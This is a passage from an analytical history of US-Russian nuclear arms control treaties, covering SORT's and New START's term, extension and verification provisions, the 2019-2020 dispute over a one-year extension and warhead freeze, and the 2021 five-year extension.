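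Biden's better argument for putting the promise in a treaty came from 1991, when George H. W. Bush withdrew most American short-range nuclear weapons and the Soviet leadership promised to do the same, without a formal agreement. A decade later, Biden said, Americans were still arguing about whether Russia had a few thousand of these weapons or 10,000. A treaty at least recorded what each government had to do, though under SORT neither could accuse the other of missing the limit until the final day.

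### Who could extend it

SORT's extension clause was even less restrictive than START I's, because it required no meeting before the end of the term and set no length for an extension. The administration told the Senate that an extension would not be automatic and would not need the Senate's consent, because the treaty already authorised it. On that reading, a president could have agreed with Russia to extend the one-day ceiling to ten years without a Senate vote.

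Levin objected that a Congressional Research Service study had treated extending a treaty as making a new one, which meant going back to the Senate. He asked for 60 days' notice and consultation before a president extended the treaty or withdrew from it, with an exception for national security, but he did not ask for a vote on extension. The Senate defeated all the amendments that came to a vote. In its resolution of approval, it only urged the president to consult.

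The Senate partly made up for the treaty's lack of milestones by imposing a reporting duty on the president, though it could not impose one on Russia. Its resolution required the president to report every year on American warhead numbers, the best estimate of Russia's, the cuts each side planned for that year, and whether the two governments were considering extending START I's inspections.

### Inspections that ended three years too soon

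The last item on that list mattered because SORT had no inspections of its own. In 2002 both governments wanted some way of checking the reductions, but Russia wanted a formal system of inspections and data exchanges, while the United States wanted looser cooperation, and they could not agree on which START I measures to borrow. They promised to continue talks after the signing but did not hold them until 2006. In the meantime the presidents declared that START I's verification would provide "the foundation" for confidence in the new reductions.

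START I was due to end three years before SORT's limit applied. Lugar pointed out the gap to Powell in July 2002 and asked whether the two governments should deal with it before ratification. Powell said that by 2009 the United States would either know what it needed to know or could propose extending START I's provisions. He added that the matter did not seem pressing, with "some 7 years to find an answer to that question".

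A single five-year extension of START I would have kept inspections going through the one day SORT's limit applied, but neither government wanted one. Without an extension, there would have been no inspections for the three years before that day.

START I was a poor way to check SORT even while it was in force. Its inspectors checked that each missile carried no more warheads than the maximum assigned to its type. They might not be able to tell how many fewer it carried, and SORT's limit, at least as the United States understood it, depended on the actual number. Lugar argued that American teams helping to dismantle missiles in Russia gave a better view than any inspection clause. The teams worked under the Nunn-Lugar programme, which paid for securing and destroying former Soviet weapons. They saw missiles destroyed, four a month at one site, but could not learn from this how many warheads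 the missiles still in service carried.

Powell accepted that SORT was "not constructed to be verifiable" as American law defines the term, and maintained that a friendly relationship did not require verification. The implementation commission could have filled part of the gap, and American officials had said it would work out further measures. But it rarely met, partly because the treaty had so few rules to discuss.

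### Superseded before the date arrived

New START superseded SORT in February 2011, as SORT's Article IV allowed, almost two years before SORT's limit would have applied. Neither government therefore had to certify that it was under 2,200 warheads on 31 December 2012, or decide whether to extend the treaty past that date.

The smooth reductions are therefore weak evidence about the treaty's design. Both governments had chosen their numbers before they signed, and the United States reached its number early. Nobody learned what either would have done if it had decided in, say, 2010 that it wanted 3,000 warheads again. SORT would have permitted that for two more years, and after START I lapsed no other treaty would have prevented it.

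Replacing SORT also delayed the next warhead ceiling to February 2018. From December 2009 until then, neither country was under a treaty ceiling on strategic warheads, although at least one treaty on the subject was always in force. In the preamble to New START ("The World and Japan" Database, 2010), the two governments welcomed "the implementation" of SORT, although they signed New START in April 2010, more than two and a half years before SORT's only limit was due.

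## New START's ten years plus up to five, 2010

The American and Russian presidents agreed how long New START would last before they settled its limits. The White House's *Joint Understanding for the START Follow-on Treaty* (2009), which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in Moscow on 6 July 2009, gave ranges of 500 to 1,100 for missiles and bombers and 1,500 to 1,675 for warheads. It set the duration at ten years, unless a later treaty replaced this one sooner. The item on duration had no option to extend. The negotiators added one over the next nine months, in Article XIV of the treaty that the presidents signed in April 2010.

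### What Article XIV provides

The treaty text puts the duration clause, the extension clause and the withdrawal clause into two paragraphs:

- The treaty stays in force for ten years unless a later agreement on strategic weapons supersedes it.
- If either party "raises the issue of extension", the parties "shall jointly consider the matter". If they decide to extend, the treaty continues "for a period of no more than five years", again unless a later agreement supersedes it.
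- Either party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must state what those events are. The treaty ends three months after the other party receives the notice, unless the notice gives a later date.

The ten years began when the treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011, so the ten months of ratification did not shorten the term. SORT had a fixed expiry date and lost a year of its planned term between signature and entry into force.

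The withdrawal clause keeps START I's requirement to give reasons, which SORT had dropped, but has SORT's three months' notice instead of START I's six. In a statement issued alongside the treaty, Russia suggested that it might count growth in American missile defences as an extraordinary event, and withdraw, if that growth threatened its strategic forces. The statement had no legal force, but Russia could still withdraw on those grounds because Article XIV lets each party judge its own supreme interests.

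According to the Arms Control Association, the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 required the administration to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from New START. With the treaty's own three-month notice period, an American withdrawal would have taken about seven months.

### What the drafters dropped from START I

START I's Article XVII required the parties to meet at least a year before the term ended, and let them extend the treaty by five years at a time without limit. New START limits extension to five years in total, but allows shorter extensions. The parties need to meet only if one of them asks to discuss an extension, and the treaty sets no date for this.

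The loss of the compulsory meeting may seem minor, since it had not led to an extension of START I. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) records that all five parties discussed an extension in November 2008 but did not agree on a course of action.

But the old clause at least required the parties to discuss extension by a set date. Under the same rule, the New START parties would have had to meet by 5 February 2020. Russia had already raised extension in a diplomatic note of 20 December 2019, according to a legal study in the journal Russia in Global Affairs (2020). In February 2020, Russia also proposed a meeting of legal experts from the two foreign ministries, which Washington avoided. As far as the study could establish, the United States had sent no official reply by the end of May.

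Some Russian experts, including the former ambassador Sergey Batsanov, argued that this contradicted the duty to "jointly consider the matter". The word "shall" does make joint consideration a duty, but Article XIV sets no deadline or procedure for it, so a government could answer that it was still reviewing its position, as American officials were saying at the time. Even a clear breach would not have stopped the treaty from expiring after ten years.

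The loss of unlimited renewals mattered more. START I could in principle have been extended indefinitely, five years at a time. On the usual reading of Article XIV, New START's latest possible end date, 5 February 2026, was fixed when the treaty took effect.

### Why ten years, and why five

*New START ABA*, the State Department's article-by-article analysis, which accompanied the treaty to the Senate in May 2010, restates Article XIV without explaining why the term is ten years or why extensions are limited to five. The Senate committee's history of the negotiations doesn't explain either number, so the reasons have to be inferred from the rest of the treaty and its predecessors.

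New START's ten-year term had to be longer than its reduction period. Article II gave the parties seven years to reach the central limits, and ten was the next round number. Ten years was also close to SORT's planned duration, about ten and a half years from signature. The five-year limit on extension probably came from START I, where every extension was five years. The total of fifteen years matches START I's original term, so the negotiators may have been aiming for the same length with the last five years optional.

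The seven-year reduction period may explain the ten-year term, but seven years itself seems generous. START I had also allowed seven years, but for much deeper cuts. New START began with forces already close to SORT's ceiling of 2,200. Kristensen (2009), in *START Follow-On*, called seven years "a very long timeline" for a treaty that would not force either side to change very much. Pavel Podvig (2009), who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, thought the pace "leisurely, to put it mildly", and complained that a ten-year term put no pressure on anyone to sign a new agreement until 2019. He added that if the treaty worked well, the two countries might not need another one, since they had other ways of reducing their forces.

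His date was about right. Putin had said in 2018 that Russia was ready to extend, but until late 2019 Russian officials attached conditions, mainly about how the United States had converted some of its bombers and submarine launchers to non-nuclear use. Russia offered an extension without conditions in December 2019, fourteen months before the end of the term.

The five-year maximum may also have had a constitutional purpose. This is an inference from the text, since the State Department's analysis does not give it as a reason. The department told senators in that analysis that an agreement to extend "would not be subject to the advice and consent of the Senate". Senators who approved the treaty in December 2010 were therefore authorising up to fifteen years of limits, and because of the maximum they knew that total in advance. SORT's extension clause had set no maximum, and Senator Levin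 had objected to a president prolonging a treaty without going back to the Senate.

Russia treated its own consent differently. The study in Russia in Global Affairs argues that the Russian parliament agreed in 2011 to be bound for a fixed ten years, and that under a 1995 law on treaties an agreement to extend counts as a separate treaty. Parliament could have given the president the power to extend New START in advance. It had done something similar in 2007, when it suspended Russia's part in a treaty on conventional forces in Europe and left the decision to resume to the president. The 2011 law on New START included no such provision. Some Russian specialists disagreed, and thought parliament had already consented to an extension by ratifying a treaty with an extension clause.

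An American official said in March 2020 that the extension was "already baked into the text of the treaty" and would take only an exchange of diplomatic notes. Extension under Article XIV therefore needed one signature in Washington but, in the Russian government's view, an act of parliament in Moscow. The study estimated that the whole process would take at least 45 to 55 days, which mattered because the treaty set no deadline for starting it.

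### One extension, several, or an amendment

Officials on both sides accepted that an extension could be shorter than five years. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, called this "possible from the legal standpoint" in August 2019. The treaty's text is less clear about whether the parties could extend more than once.

Christopher Ford, who had been responsible for arms control at the State Department under President Trump, assumed that New START could be extended in several short steps, up to the five-year maximum. He argued in PBS's *U.S. and Russia agree to extend limits on nuclear arms* (2021) that the United States "could have extended it incrementally and used successive extensions" as a bargaining tool. The research organisation RAND (2020) described the option as "a total of up to five years", which fits his assumption.

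The wording leaves some doubt about whether New START could be extended more than once. Article XIV refers to "a period" of no more than five years, whereas START I, which the drafters knew, expressly allowed further periods. A lawyer who thought the omission deliberate would conclude that the treaty could be extended only once, even if for less than five years. On that view, a one-year extension in 2021 would have prevented the parties from using the other four years.

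If both governments had wanted a second short extension, the doubt probably would not have stopped them, since neither would have had any reason to claim that the treaty forbade it. The Senate or the Russian parliament could have objected, but the Senate would have had a weak case as long as the total stayed within five years, because it had already approved that much. The question never came up, because the 2021 extension used all five years at once.

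The text could also be read to allow repeated extensions of up to five years each, which would have let the parties extend the treaty again in 2026. UIAMP's *The Potential Extension of New START* holds that the treaty legally could not be extended again after 2021. President Putin's offer of September 2025 is consistent with that, because it covered only the central limits, not the treaty itself. It is weak evidence, though, since Russia had already suspended the treaty and had other reasons not to prolong it. The comparison with START I is a better argument against repeated extensions, because START I allowed an unlimited series of five-year extensions and the drafters of New START left that provision out.

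The parties could still have prolonged the treaty by amending it. Article XV allows either party to propose an amendment, which enters into force by the same procedure as the treaty itself. The treaty's joint commission could not have prolonged the treaty, because the commission may change only the protocol, and only where substantive rights and obligations stay the same.

An amendment would have needed a new two-thirds vote in the US Senate, which had approved New START by 71 votes to 26, six more than required. It would also have needed Russian ratification, which had taken eight months in 2010 and 2011. The original treaty took ten months from signature to entry into force. At that pace, the two governments would have had to sign an amendment by about April 2025 to keep the limits in force after February 2026.

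The United States and Russia had extended an earlier nuclear agreement more quickly than that. The 1992 agreement behind the Nunn-Lugar programme ran for seven years, and the two governments signed protocols in 1999 and 2006 that each added seven more. Russia applied both protocols provisionally and didn't ratify them until 2008. But the agreement didn't limit American forces, so it didn't raise the same questions in Washington.

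### The three treaties compared

| | START I | SORT | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 15 years from entry into force | Until 31 December 2012 | 10 years from entry into force |
| Extension | Five years at a time, with no maximum number; the parties must meet a year before the end to consider it | By agreement, for any length | Up to five years; the parties must consider it if either asks |
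| Notice of withdrawal | Six months, with reasons | Three months, without reasons | Three months, with reasons |
| If nothing is agreed | The treaty ends | The treaty ends | The treaty ends |
| Time allowed to reach the final ceiling | 7 years | About 9½ years | 7 years |
| Time under the final ceiling | 15 − 7 = 8 years | One day as planned; none in fact, because New START replaced it | 10 − 7 = 3 years; 15 − 7 = 8 with the extension |

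Between 2002 and 2010 the two governments negotiated changes to the length of the term, the notice period and the rules on extension, but all three treaties expire if the parties do nothing.

The last row is a better guide to what each treaty could achieve than the headline term. Article II of New START sets limits that apply "seven years after entry into force of this Treaty and thereafter", but those limits could last only as long as the treaty. Without an extension, New START would have kept the parties under its ceilings for 30 percent of its term, compared with 53 percent for START I.

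Both parties had completed their reductions by February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the extension added five years at the final limits. It lengthened the treaty's term by half, but increased the time under those limits from three years to eight. A new ten-year treaty with another seven-year reduction schedule would have given the parties only three years at its lower limits, though New START's limits could have stayed in place during the reductions. This is a good argument for extending a cap that has already been reached, at least while nobody has a better one ready.

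With the extension, New START gave the parties seven years to reduce and eight at the ceiling, the same as START I. But START I bound them for all fifteen years from the start, while New START's last five years needed a new decision by both governments. They completed the extension two days before the treaty would have expired. Without it, New START would have ended on 5 February 2021, three years after the deadline for reductions.

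Negotiators can also gain time under a ceiling by shortening the reduction period. If New START had allowed three years for reductions instead of seven, its original term would have included seven years at the limits, and the extension would have mattered less. The two militaries might not have finished in three years, but Kristensen's and Podvig's complaints suggest they could have finished in less than seven.

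The count leaves out what the treaty did before 2018. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year and received an updated database every six months, so the treaty also provided information during the reductions. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American strategic forces, told the Senate committee that without the treaty nothing would constrain the Russians and "we have no insight into what they're doing". The United States would have to guess or estimate the size and capability of Russian forces, and might then build too many or too few weapons. The count also overstates the later years, because Russia's suspension covered nearly three of the eight.

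The duration of the limits mattered more for New START than for START I, because New START's reductions were easier to reverse. Under START I, a party that wanted to stop counting a missile silo had to dig it out to a depth of at least eight metres or blow it up to a depth of at least six. The Congressional Research Service calls New START's rules for converting and eliminating launchers "far less demanding", and the treaty did not limit warheads in storage. The Senate committee saw this as an advantage, because American missiles and bombers could carry more warheads than the treaty allowed in service, and the United States could reload them from storage if a warhead type failed or relations with Russia collapsed. Russia could also reload its own missiles once the limits ended.

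## The dispute over extension, 2017 to 2020: China, a warhead freeze and one year or five

When Donald Trump became president in January 2017, New START had four years left to run, and Article XIV let either government raise an extension at any time. Serious talks did not begin until the summer of 2020. Reif and Bugos (2020), in *New START in Limbo Ahead of U.S. Election*, point out that Trump's officials repeatedly criticised the treaty and waited more than three years to open serious arms control talks with Russia. Both writers worked for the Arms Control Association, which campaigned for an extension. The dates support their criticism of the delay from December 2019 onwards, but before that Russia had attached its own conditions to an extension.

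### What Washington had against the treaty

The administration objected mainly to what New START left out. China was not a party, and in 2019 John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, argued that Cold War-style bilateral talks made no sense "when you're in a multipolar nuclear world", as the Arms Control Association's *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START* reports. The treaty did not limit short-range or stored warheads, and the Defense Department thought Russia had up to 2,000 short-range warheads and was adding more. Officials also complained about the new long-range weapons that President Putin had unveiled.

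Marshall Billingslea, whom Trump appointed as special envoy for arms control in April 2020, also complained about verification. He said that Russia had not been required to share test data from its new missiles, that inspections were too infrequent, and that inspectors waited too long to reach the place they had asked to see.

Russia answered part of this on 17 April 2020, when its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told Secretary of State Mike Pompeo that New START could cover two of the new weapons, the Sarmat heavy missile and the Avangard, a warhead carrier that glides to its target at very high speed. Topychkanov reports this in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Senator Edward Markey said experts expected Russia to deploy none of the other new weapons during an extension.

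The complaints about verification were weaker. The State Department had certified in January 2020 that Russia was complying, and the deputy head of US Strategic Command, Vice Admiral David Kriete, had said in 2019 that the inspections gave "great insight" into Russian forces. The complaint that the treaty left out short-range weapons was valid, but an extension could not fix that. The Senate had asked in 2010 for the next agreement to include them. Both governments said they were willing to discuss covering more weapons, but Russia wanted to extend the treaty first, and the United States wanted something in return for extending it.

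### Putin's offer of December 2019

In April 2019 Trump called for arms control that would include China and every type of Russian nuclear weapon. The following month he said he had spoken to the Chinese and that they "very much would like to be a part of that deal". But China repeatedly said it was not interested, according to Arms Control Today.

At a meeting of defence officials on 5 December 2019, Putin said Russia was ready to extend New START by the end of the year "without any preconditions" (TASS, *Russia ready to extend New START by year-end without any preconditions*). He added that he was stating this formally to prevent any misreading, and he repeated the offer on 19 December. Under his offer, other weapons could be left to separate talks after the extension.

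Russia had therefore stopped making its complaint about converted American launchers and bombers a condition of extension, but in 2020 it still alleged that the United States was 101 launchers and bombers over the limit.

Early in 2020, the Arms Control Association's *Russia Warns Time Running Out for New START* reported that Russian officials had also begun to warn that time was short. Their parliament had to approve an extension, and they did not want to be pressing Washington at the height of the presidential campaign, though they ended up doing so.

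### Why China refused

Soon after his appointment, Billingslea said in an interview that Russia must "bring the Chinese to the negotiating table" before it thought about any extension. The interview, reprinted in the Luxembourg Forum's *Envoy Says China Is Key to New Arms Deal with Russia*, presents an extension without China as unlikely. He was less definite in public on 21 May, when Morrison asked whether he could recommend an extension if China had not joined and he declined to speculate (Morrison 2020, *Special Presidential Envoy Marshall Billingslea on the Future of Nuclear Arms Control*).

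Billingslea based the demand partly on Russia's own statements. His Russian counterpart, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov, had said that the two countries could not keep limiting their weapons forever while others built up theirs. But Ryabkov held that whether to join was China's sovereign decision. Russia also wanted any wider treaty to include Britain and France, a condition the United States rejected.

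China had far fewer warheads than the United States and Russia, which each had about 6,000, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. Outside estimates gave China about 300, and the Pentagon's annual report of September 2020 put the figure in the low 200s. An equal ceiling at New START's 1,550 deployed warheads would have let China expand its arsenal several times over, while a ceiling near its existing number would have committed it to permanent inferiority. American officials did not explain which kind of limit they wanted. Lavrov complained in July that Washington should "at least document what they have in mind".

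On 8 July Fu Cong, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said it was unrealistic to expect China to join talks on reductions when its arsenal was so much smaller than the American one. He said China would "be happy to participate the next day" if the United States came down to the Chinese level, but that he knew this would not happen (CNN, 2020). Fu also called the American invitation a ploy to create a pretext for leaving New START. He offered instead to discuss nuclear risks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *U.S. Modifies Arms Control Aims with Russia*).

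Billingslea reasonably wanted limits on China's stockpile before it grew, since the Pentagon expected it to at least double within a decade. He also argued that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged China to take part, because it requires its members to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race. But a doubled Chinese stockpile would still have been less than a tenth the size of the American one, so a five-year extension of New START would not have left the United States exposed to China.

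Washington also offered China little. When Morrison asked in May what Beijing might want, Billingslea replied that he was "much more interested in what China needs to do" and suggested that a seat beside the two largest nuclear powers would give China the status it sought.

### Vienna, and how the demand softened

Billingslea and Ryabkov first met in Vienna on 22 June. The Americans put Chinese flags at empty seats and published a photograph, which China dismissed as "performance art". The two sides set up working groups, but Russia said one of them would cover only nuclear doctrine, while the United States said it would also cover arsenals. Afterwards, Billingslea spoke of "leaving all options available" on the treaty (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *No Progress Toward Extending New START*).

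The demand that China join at once faded over the next two months:

- **21 July.** At Billingslea's Senate hearing the committee's Republican chairman, James Risch, said the talks would probably be "bilateral as opposed to trilateral". Billingslea answered that efforts with Russia and China needed to "converge" on a three-way arrangement.
- **30 July.** Trump called China "a much lesser nuclear power" than Russia and said he would deal with Russia first, after which the two would go to China together.
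- **18 August.** After a second round in Vienna, Billingslea said the United States was not proposing to amend New START to include China. The next framework had to be one that China could join later.

The last statement made the change official. The Congressional Research Service's *Status of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Talks* (2020) notes that he no longer insisted that China participate before the United States would agree to extend.

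He replaced that demand with two others. Russia would have to sign a politically binding framework for a new treaty covering all nuclear warheads, and accept changes to New START's verification. The United States would then consider an extension of unspecified length. Billingslea ruled out limits on American missile defences, which Russia had wanted to discuss for years, so a possible extension was all the United States offered.

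Ryabkov answered that any additions to New START were "impossible both for political and procedural reasons" and that Russia would not make concessions to get an extension. The procedural objection was sound, since an amendment needed ratification and the treaty had fewer than six months left.

In September Billingslea told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Washington would add conditions if Russia did not accept the framework before the American election on 3 November. If the treaty expired, he said, the United States would immediately begin increasing its deployed arsenal. Ryabkov replied that there were "no grounds for any kind of deal" on those terms (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *U.S., Russia Hit Impasse on New START*).

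### The October offers

Trump's national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, met the secretary of Russia's Security Council, Nikolai Patrushev, in Geneva on 2 October. Billingslea and Ryabkov met in Helsinki on 5 October. The Congressional Research Service dates their meeting to 12 October, but Topychkanov and the Arms Control Association give 5 October.

On 13 October Billingslea described a narrower proposal than August's. The United States would extend New START "for some period of time" if Russia agreed to a freeze capping all nuclear warheads at existing numbers. He claimed there was an "agreement in principle at the highest levels", which he also called a gentleman's agreement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Disagree on Prospect for Arms Control Deal* reports that the Russian Foreign Ministry called the American account a "delusion". Ryabkov said a freeze on its own was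 unacceptable because it ignored missile defences, space weapons and delivery vehicles, and that Washington would not get a deal to announce before its election.

The two governments' positions over the following week were these:

| Date in 2020 | Government | Extension | Warhead freeze | Verification of the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–16 October | United States | One year | Yes, on all warheads | Required |
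| 16 October | Russia (Putin) | At least one year, unconditional | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 20 October | Russia (Foreign Ministry) | One year | Yes, as a political commitment for the same year | None; no "additional demands" |
| 20 October | United States (reply) | One year | Yes | Required, with the terms agreed before the extension |

Putin made his proposal to Russia's Security Council. The Russian Mission in Geneva's *Russia's new initiatives on nuclear missile arms control* (2020) gives his reason as allowing time for substantive talks without losing the treaty. O'Brien rejected the proposal the same day as a "non-starter" without a freeze. According to The Moscow Times, he said the Americans had already offered a one-year extension with a freeze and had believed after the Geneva talks that the Russians would accept.

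Four days later Russia accepted part of it. In a statement that RFE/RL's *As Clock Ticks, Washington and Moscow Tiptoe Toward Extension Of Nuclear Arms* quotes in English, the Foreign Ministry offered a joint commitment to freeze "the number of nuclear warheads that each side possesses". Russia had resisted any such limit before. Its only condition was that the United States add no further demands.

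The State Department welcomed the offer within hours and said it was ready to meet at once "to finalize a verifiable agreement". Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador to international organisations in Vienna, asked on Twitter whether "verifiable" referred only to New START's existing inspections. The United States wanted more than those. That day a senior American official told The Wall Street Journal that each side should declare its total number of warheads, both deployed and stored, and that monitors should eventually stand outside warhead factories. The official said that although the monitors could wait, Russia had to agree now to technical talks about them.

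Billingslea said the two sides were "very, very close to a deal". Ryabkov told the news agency Interfax on 22 October that Russia had already made two concessions, the one-year extension and the freeze, and that the Americans should drop verification in return. On 23 October Putin's spokesman said experts would meet within days, but Ryabkov said there would be no meeting unless Washington accepted the offer of 20 October. On 27 October Ryabkov said the two sides were "certainly not on the verge of any kind of agreement" (Interfax, 2020).

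### Definitions and verification

By late October the two governments had agreed on the length of the extension and, in principle, on a freeze, but not on what to freeze, at what number, or how to verify it.

In a speech on 17 November, Billingslea (2020), in *Arms Control and the New START Treaty*, asked "what is a warhead and how many will be allowed under the cap". He said the United States had suggested answers and Russia had not replied. Each side had about 6,000 warheads including retired ones, while Diakov, Neuneck and Rusten (2020), in *New START*, put the number that each side could deploy at about 4,000. Counting retired warheads would therefore raise the cap by about 2,000, more than the treaty's entire limit on deployed warheads. Russia's statement did not address whether they counted. When Interfax asked Ryabkov whether the freeze covered short-range weapons, he replied only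 that it covered the number of nuclear charges.

New START's inspections could not have settled the matter. The treaty did not count warheads that had been taken off missiles and put into storage, as the former American diplomat Steven Pifer explained in *Hope for Nuclear Arms Control?*, published by CISAC at Stanford. Counting every warhead would require more intrusive access than either military had ever accepted. Factory monitors could count the new warheads each side made, but the total would be accurate only if each side had honestly declared its starting stockpile. Russia had also spent years getting rid of such monitors. Lavrov recalled in November that American inspectors had once been stationed outside Russian military plants, and said there was "no coming back to this system".

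Pavel Podvig suggested that Russia might have been ready to promise not to add warheads because nobody could verify the promise. The United States had some experience with unverifiable promises from the 1991 pledges on short-range weapons, which Billingslea accused Putin of abandoning. Billingslea called a freeze without definitions, data or a verification plan a "fake freeze".

He had a point, but it is not clear that an unverified freeze would have harmed the United States much. Billingslea himself said in May that his country was modernising its forces without significantly increasing their number, so a freeze would not have blocked anything it planned to do that year. If Russia had cheated, New START's own limits and data exchanges would still have applied. The main drawback was that Russia could have cited the freeze in the next negotiation as proof that a cap on all warheads needed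 no inspectors. That looks like a smaller risk than the possible loss of the treaty itself.

### Did the deadline give leverage?

Billingslea thought the approaching expiry put more pressure on Russia than on the United States. He said in May that the Russians "very much need an extension of New START in their own minds" and that America knew how "to spend the adversary into oblivion" if it came to an arms race. In September he said the administration would be "extremely happy" to let the treaty end.

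The best evidence for his view is that Russia changed its position. It had wanted a five-year extension with no freeze, and by 20 October it was offering a one-year extension with a freeze. It offered the freeze within a week of calling it unacceptable. Billingslea claimed to have achieved in six months something the Obama administration had failed to do in eight years.

But the threat was less frightening than he supposed. Diakov and colleagues cite an estimate by the PIR Center, a Russian research organisation, that without the treaty the United States could put 3,570 warheads on its existing forces and Russia 3,205. Either could therefore more than double its deployed force by adding stored warheads, and the American advantage was small. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that returning to SORT's levels would add nothing to planned Pentagon spending. The most expensive option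 it studied, which involved buying many more missiles and bombers, would cost $410 billion to $439 billion initially and $24 billion to $28 billion a year after that. The additional weapons would probably not have been available before the late 2030s.

In July 2020 the Government Accountability Office, another congressional agency, reported that the Pentagon was assuming that New START would be extended and had no plans to change its forces. Republicans and Democrats in both houses of Congress supported extension, as did many American allies. All of this was public and available to Russian officials.

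Billingslea's argument also depended on Russia wanting the treaty more than the United States did. Russia denied this, and Lavrov said in July that if Washington did not agree to extend, "we will not insist". A negotiating government would say that whatever it thought, so his statement proves little, but Russia never agreed to the verification terms, even as the deadline approached.

If the attempt failed, the United States would also lose the treaty's notifications, data exchanges and inspections, which it valued. The two sides had exchanged 21,293 notifications under New START by mid-December 2020, in addition to regular data updates. Losing inspections would matter less in the short run, because the pandemic had stopped them in March, after each side had done only two of its eighteen for the year. That made the data exchanges more important. Kriete had said that without the treaty's procedures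 "we would have to go look for other ways to fill in the gaps". Diakov and colleagues said that gaps in each side's knowledge would grow over time.

Andrey Baklitskiy, a Russian arms control researcher, concluded that the tactic failed because Trump's conditions were unrealistic (Baklitskiy (2021), in *A New Start for Arms Control?*). I would draw a narrower conclusion, that the deadline led Russia to promise something it could break without being caught, but not to concede anything on inspection.

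### One year or five

Supporters of a short extension wanted to keep pressure on Russia. Billingslea would not say how many years he had in mind, only that it depended on "how flexible the Russian leadership will be". Some Democrats also favored a short extension. Victoria Nuland, whom President Biden later made a senior State Department official, wrote in the summer of 2020 that the treaty should continue for only a year or two, so that Washington could use it to get Russia to negotiate on other issues.

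Another reason the administration chose one year was that it planned to use the time to turn the freeze into a formal treaty that would include China. New START took ten months from signature to entry into force, so at that pace negotiators would have had about two months to write its successor and persuade China to sign.

Reif and Bugos argued that a new agreement of the kind Trump wanted could take years, and that preparing a series of short extensions would distract from the main talks. Russia's parliament would have had to approve each one. It was also unclear whether Article XIV allowed more than one extension. In a letter to Trump on 8 September, four senators, two from each party, argued that the two governments were unlikely to negotiate and ratify anything new before February. They said the United States should therefore extend the treaty and use the time to talk to Russia and China.

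Putin's October offer complicates the choice, because he himself proposed "at least a year" after months of asking for five. He may have concluded that he could get only one year from Trump. A one-year extension would also have carried the treaty past the American election, whoever won.

### The election, and how close the two sides came

Joe Biden had said during the campaign that he would extend New START without conditions, and by October he led in the polls. Russia therefore had reason to expect a better offer if it waited. Waiting carried some risk, because Biden would take office on 20 January 2021, sixteen days before the treaty expired, and Russian officials had said that their own procedures could take up to five weeks.

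Billingslea's threat to demand more after 3 November was meant to discourage Russia from waiting, and it could work only if Trump won. On 9 November, after Trump's defeat, Deputy Secretary of State Stephen Biegun said that holding out for Biden was still "a little bit of a gamble" for Russia, though perhaps less of one than two weeks earlier. He named verification and the definition of a warhead as the remaining obstacles. Ryabkov replied the next day that there was nothing new in the American position (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *New START Deal to Wait for Biden*). Lavrov said on 12 November that Russia would "wait until the dust settles".

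The record does not support Billingslea's claim of an agreement at the highest levels. Russia denied it at the time, and neither government published a text. A senior Biden administration official later said the administration had "not seen anything to suggest" that the two sides had agreed on the reported terms (Reif and Bugos, 2021, *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years*). The official served in a rival administration but had less reason than Billingslea to exaggerate.

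Russia's statement of 20 October is firmer evidence, because the government published it. It shows that Russia would accept, at least on paper, a one-year limit on its total number of warheads. It doesn't show that Russia would have declared that number. It is also poor evidence of what more time or more pressure would have achieved, since the treaty's expiry date and the election gave Russia opposite incentives at the same time.

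Billingslea believed that the offer would bind his successors' negotiations in any case, and said on 20 October that Russia's agreement in principle "now sets the floor for future arms control discussions". Ryabkov rejected this in January 2021. He said the freeze had come in a package with the one-year extension, and there was no reason to return to it once Washington stopped asking for one year.

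## The extension of January and February 2021

When Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, New START had sixteen days left. He had promised to extend it but had not said for how long. Reif and Bugos (2021) reported in *No Deal Yet as New START Expiration Nears* that his advisers were still considering the length at the turn of the year. Nearly 30 American arms control experts had written to Biden on 30 November 2020 asking for the full five years without conditions, but some advisers reportedly preferred a shorter period.

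Russia would have accepted either a five-year extension or a shorter one. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov repeated the five-year offer on 30 November 2020, and on 17 December President Putin called for an extension of at least one year. Ryabkov warned on 7 December that the Russian procedure would involve "numerous steps" amounting to a full ratification, and that the timing was "challenging".

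### Fourteen days

- **20 January.** On the day of the inauguration, the Russian Foreign Ministry signalled that Moscow was ready to prolong the treaty, according to OSW's *Russia obtains an extension to the START-3 treaty* (2021), an analysis from a Warsaw research institute. START-3 is the Russian name for New START.
- **21 January.** The Washington Post reported that Biden would seek five years, and his press secretary, Jen Psaki, confirmed it later that day. Over the following days Russian diplomats held talks at the State Department, and Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, spoke by telephone with Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan.
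- **26 January.** Biden and Putin held their first call. The White House's *Readout of President Joseph R. Biden, Jr. Call with President Vladimir Putin* (2021) records that they agreed to have their teams "work urgently to complete the extension by February 5". In Moscow on the same day, the American ambassador, John Sullivan, and Ryabkov exchanged diplomatic notes, and Putin sent a ratification bill to parliament.
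- **27 January.** The lower house, the State Duma, approved the bill by 399 votes to 0 with no abstentions, as SpaceWar's *Russia's lower house ratifies New START treaty extension* (2021) reported. The upper house, the Federation Council, approved it unanimously a few hours later.
- **29 January.** Putin signed the law.
- **3 February.** The Russian Foreign Ministry and the American embassy in Moscow exchanged a second pair of notes, and the extension took effect that day, two days before the treaty would have expired.

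The notes carry the same date as the presidents' call, so officials had probably agreed the wording beforehand.

### What the notes provided

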